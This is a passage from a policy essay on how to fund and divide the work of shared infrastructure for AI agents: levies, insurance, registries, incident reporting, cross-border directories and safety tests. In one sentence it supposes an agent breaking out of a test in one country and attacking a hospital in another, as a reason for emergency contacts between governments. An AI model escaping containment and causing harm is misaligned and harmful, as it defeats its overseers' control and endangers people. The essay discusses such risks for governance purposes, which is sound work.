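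With membership fees, some of the companies that benefit from the centre would help fund it. But members would have little reason to keep paying if the centre published its warnings, and sharing them only with members would leave out organisations like Hugging Face. As a compromise, the centre could publish warnings for free and charge for extra services, such as help searching a company's logs.

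A levy is a compulsory charge. If the government shares the cost in proportion to revenue from agents, developer i pays

Lᵢ = C × Rᵢ / R

where C is the centre's cost, Rᵢ the developer's revenue and R the industry's total revenue. If the industry earns $20 billion from agents, the rate is 0.05%. A developer with $8 billion in revenue pays $4 million, and a start-up with $2 million pays $1,000. Developers can't refuse unless they leave the country's market, but a company that gives away its model has no revenue to charge. A fee on agents' card purchases would reach users of free models too. With 2 billion purchases a year, it would come to half a cent each, though it would miss agents that never buy anything.

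A compulsory insurance law would require developers, or businesses that use agents, to insure against harm the agents might cause. Insurers would then have a reason to prevent accidents. US car insurers already fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results.

But insurers can free-ride on each other too. Suppose five equal-sized insurers pay out $100 million a year between them for agents' mistakes, and $6 million of research would cut that by 10%. Each insurer would save $2 million, so none would pay for the research alone. Together they would save $10 million, so they would all gain by splitting the cost. Five insurers can agree on this more easily than thousands of hotels could. Competition may eventually force them to pass the savings on to customers, which would leave them less reason to keep contributing unless the law requires it.

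Insurance also works badly for disasters too large or rare to price. US nuclear law partly addresses this by requiring each operator to buy private insurance and to contribute to a common pool if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. An arrangement like this gives each company a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety.

| Method | Who benefits without paying | Who can refuse to pay | Best use |
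|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Developers and businesses, beyond their ordinary taxes | Legislators, in each budget | Building and maintaining shared tests |
| Membership fees | Non-members, if the results are public | Any member | Registries and other services that members use directly |
| Levy | Hotels, cardholders and developers with no revenue | Nobody the law covers, unless they leave the market | Incident reporting |
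| Compulsory insurance | People whom safer agents protect | Insurers can decline risky customers, and criminals won't buy cover | Research on common, measurable accidents |

A levy fits incident reporting best because the people who benefit are too scattered to charge. It would also keep reports free to file. Fees make more sense for registries, since a registry can refuse to vouch for an agent whose owner hasn't paid. Compulsory insurance will probably have to wait, because insurers need records of past losses to set premiums, and an incident centre would be the best source of those records.

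### Agents that cross borders

If 40 countries negotiated in pairs to recognise one another's registers, they would need 780 agreements, whereas with a common directory each country would only have to join once.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, already runs a directory of the public keys that border officers use to check the chips in electronic passports. Countries can share their keys without giving up control of their citizens' records. A directory for agents could work the same way, with a note on how strictly each register checks identities. A hotel could then accept an ID from a register that requires a passport and refuse one from a register in another country that requires only an email address. Some countries would probably not join, as with the passport directory.

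Governments may prefer their own standards. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use its own security standard, WAPI. To comply, foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of the few Chinese companies that had access to the encryption method. China shelved the requirement in 2004 after the US objected. NIST's announcement could make other governments suspicious, because it describes one aim of its standards work as "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". They may accept a protocol more readily if it comes from the IETF or another international body that they can take part in.

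Safety tests are harder to share than ID keys. A test of whether an agent can break into a power station's computers may reveal which weaknesses a country's intelligence agencies know about and how well the country's models perform. Governments that compete over AI have good reason to keep such tests secret, even though each would be safer if the others tested their models well.

Governments can still share parts that reveal less, including sandbox designs, methods of recording tests and formats for incident reports. An international network of government AI institutes ran joint tests of agents in 2025, so some cooperation is possible. The member countries are mostly on good terms, though, and rivals would probably start with emergency contacts. If an agent broke out of a test in one country and attacked a hospital in another, officials would need to know whom to call, even if their governments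 had no other agreements.

### Objections to a public role

Large companies could shape public standards around their own products. Wallsten and Oh Lam don't think this is a major problem yet, because the comments to NIST came from many kinds of company and no layer of the industry is concentrated enough for one firm to dominate. The number of comments is weak evidence against concentration, since a few companies train the most capable models and many websites depend on Cloudflare. Only one commenter, the App Association, directly warned that rules designed for giant companies could lock out small developers.

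Governments can reduce this risk by specifying results instead of designs. A rule could require that a hotel be able to trace an agent to a responsible person and learn within five minutes that its ID is no longer valid, and accept any scheme that makes this possible. NIST could also wait until at least two independent products work together before it recommends a standard, and it could pay for small developers to attend meetings.

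Public infrastructure could also make surveillance easier, and Chan notes that people may avoid government-built systems for this reason. A government that only publishes ID keys learns very little about people's agents, but one that runs the register could learn a great deal. An intelligence office might therefore reasonably identify its own agents, but it would be a bad choice to keep the register of everyone else's. Companies may likewise be reluctant to send frank incident reports to an agency that also gathers intelligence or imposes fines. A neutral organisation could receive the reports and pass on only what each agency needs.

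Many governments lack the skills to build these systems. If US intelligence agencies don't yet have a common way to identify their own agents, they are unlikely to be ready to register the public's. This is a good reason for governments not to operate the infrastructure themselves, but a weaker reason not to fund it or set rules for it. The US government, for example, pays MITRE to run CVE. Poorer countries have a more serious problem, because a business in a country without digital IDs might be unable to prove who is behind its agent. Foreign suppliers would then need to accept other evidence, such as confirmation from a bank.

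A change of government can also end public support. NIST's centre for testing AI has had three names since 2023, which referred first to "safety", then to "standards and innovation" and then to "super intelligence". It has survived, but its priorities have shifted. If one government has a 10% chance of cutting an incident centre's funding each year, the centre has only about a 35% chance of lasting ten years. If the centre had two independent funders, and could run on either one's money while it replaced the other, the chance would rise to about 90%. Other safeguards include a levy set by law, a financial reserve and open-source software that another organisation could take over.

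### A possible division

These objections are reasons for governments to set minimum rules, pay for what nobody else will, and rarely run systems themselves. The table shows one way to divide the work that fits the evidence, though no government or industry group has adopted all of it.

| Part | Builder | Payer | Rule-setter | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Competing registries, using keys that governments publish | Companies and people who register agents | Governments, for minimum checks | People without digital IDs, and agents that never register |
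| Agent IDs | Developers and network companies | Their customers | IETF and W3C | Copied and merged agents |
| Certification | Independent testers | Developers who want a certificate | Standards bodies, with public supervision | Testers who compete by being lenient |
| Agent channels | Websites and network companies | Website owners | IETF, with competition authorities checking neutrality | Small sites that rely on a provider's defaults |
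| Inter-agent communication | Companies working through open-source foundations | Foundation members, with some grants | The foundations and the IETF | Hidden links in long chains of agents |
| Commitment devices | Payment companies | The parties to each deal | Contract and competition law | Agreements that harm outsiders |
| Oversight layers | Developers and businesses that use agents | Their customers | Consumer protection agencies | Users who approve requests without reading them |
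| Incident reporting | A neutral non-profit | A levy on developers | Legislators, who define what companies must report | Near misses that staff never recognise |
| Revocation | Registries, websites and card networks | Their users, through fees | Registry contracts and payment rules | Agents that keep working through services that don't check |
| Circuit breakers | Payment networks and exchanges | The same companies | Financial regulators | The open web, which has no central switch |
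| Rollbacks | Banks and card networks | Merchants, card issuers and developers, partly through insurance | Payment law and card-network rules | Leaked data, physical harm and most cryptocurrency payments |
| Shared tests | Non-profits, universities and government institutes | Grants, including money for maintenance | Test hosts, with outside review | Tests that governments won't share |
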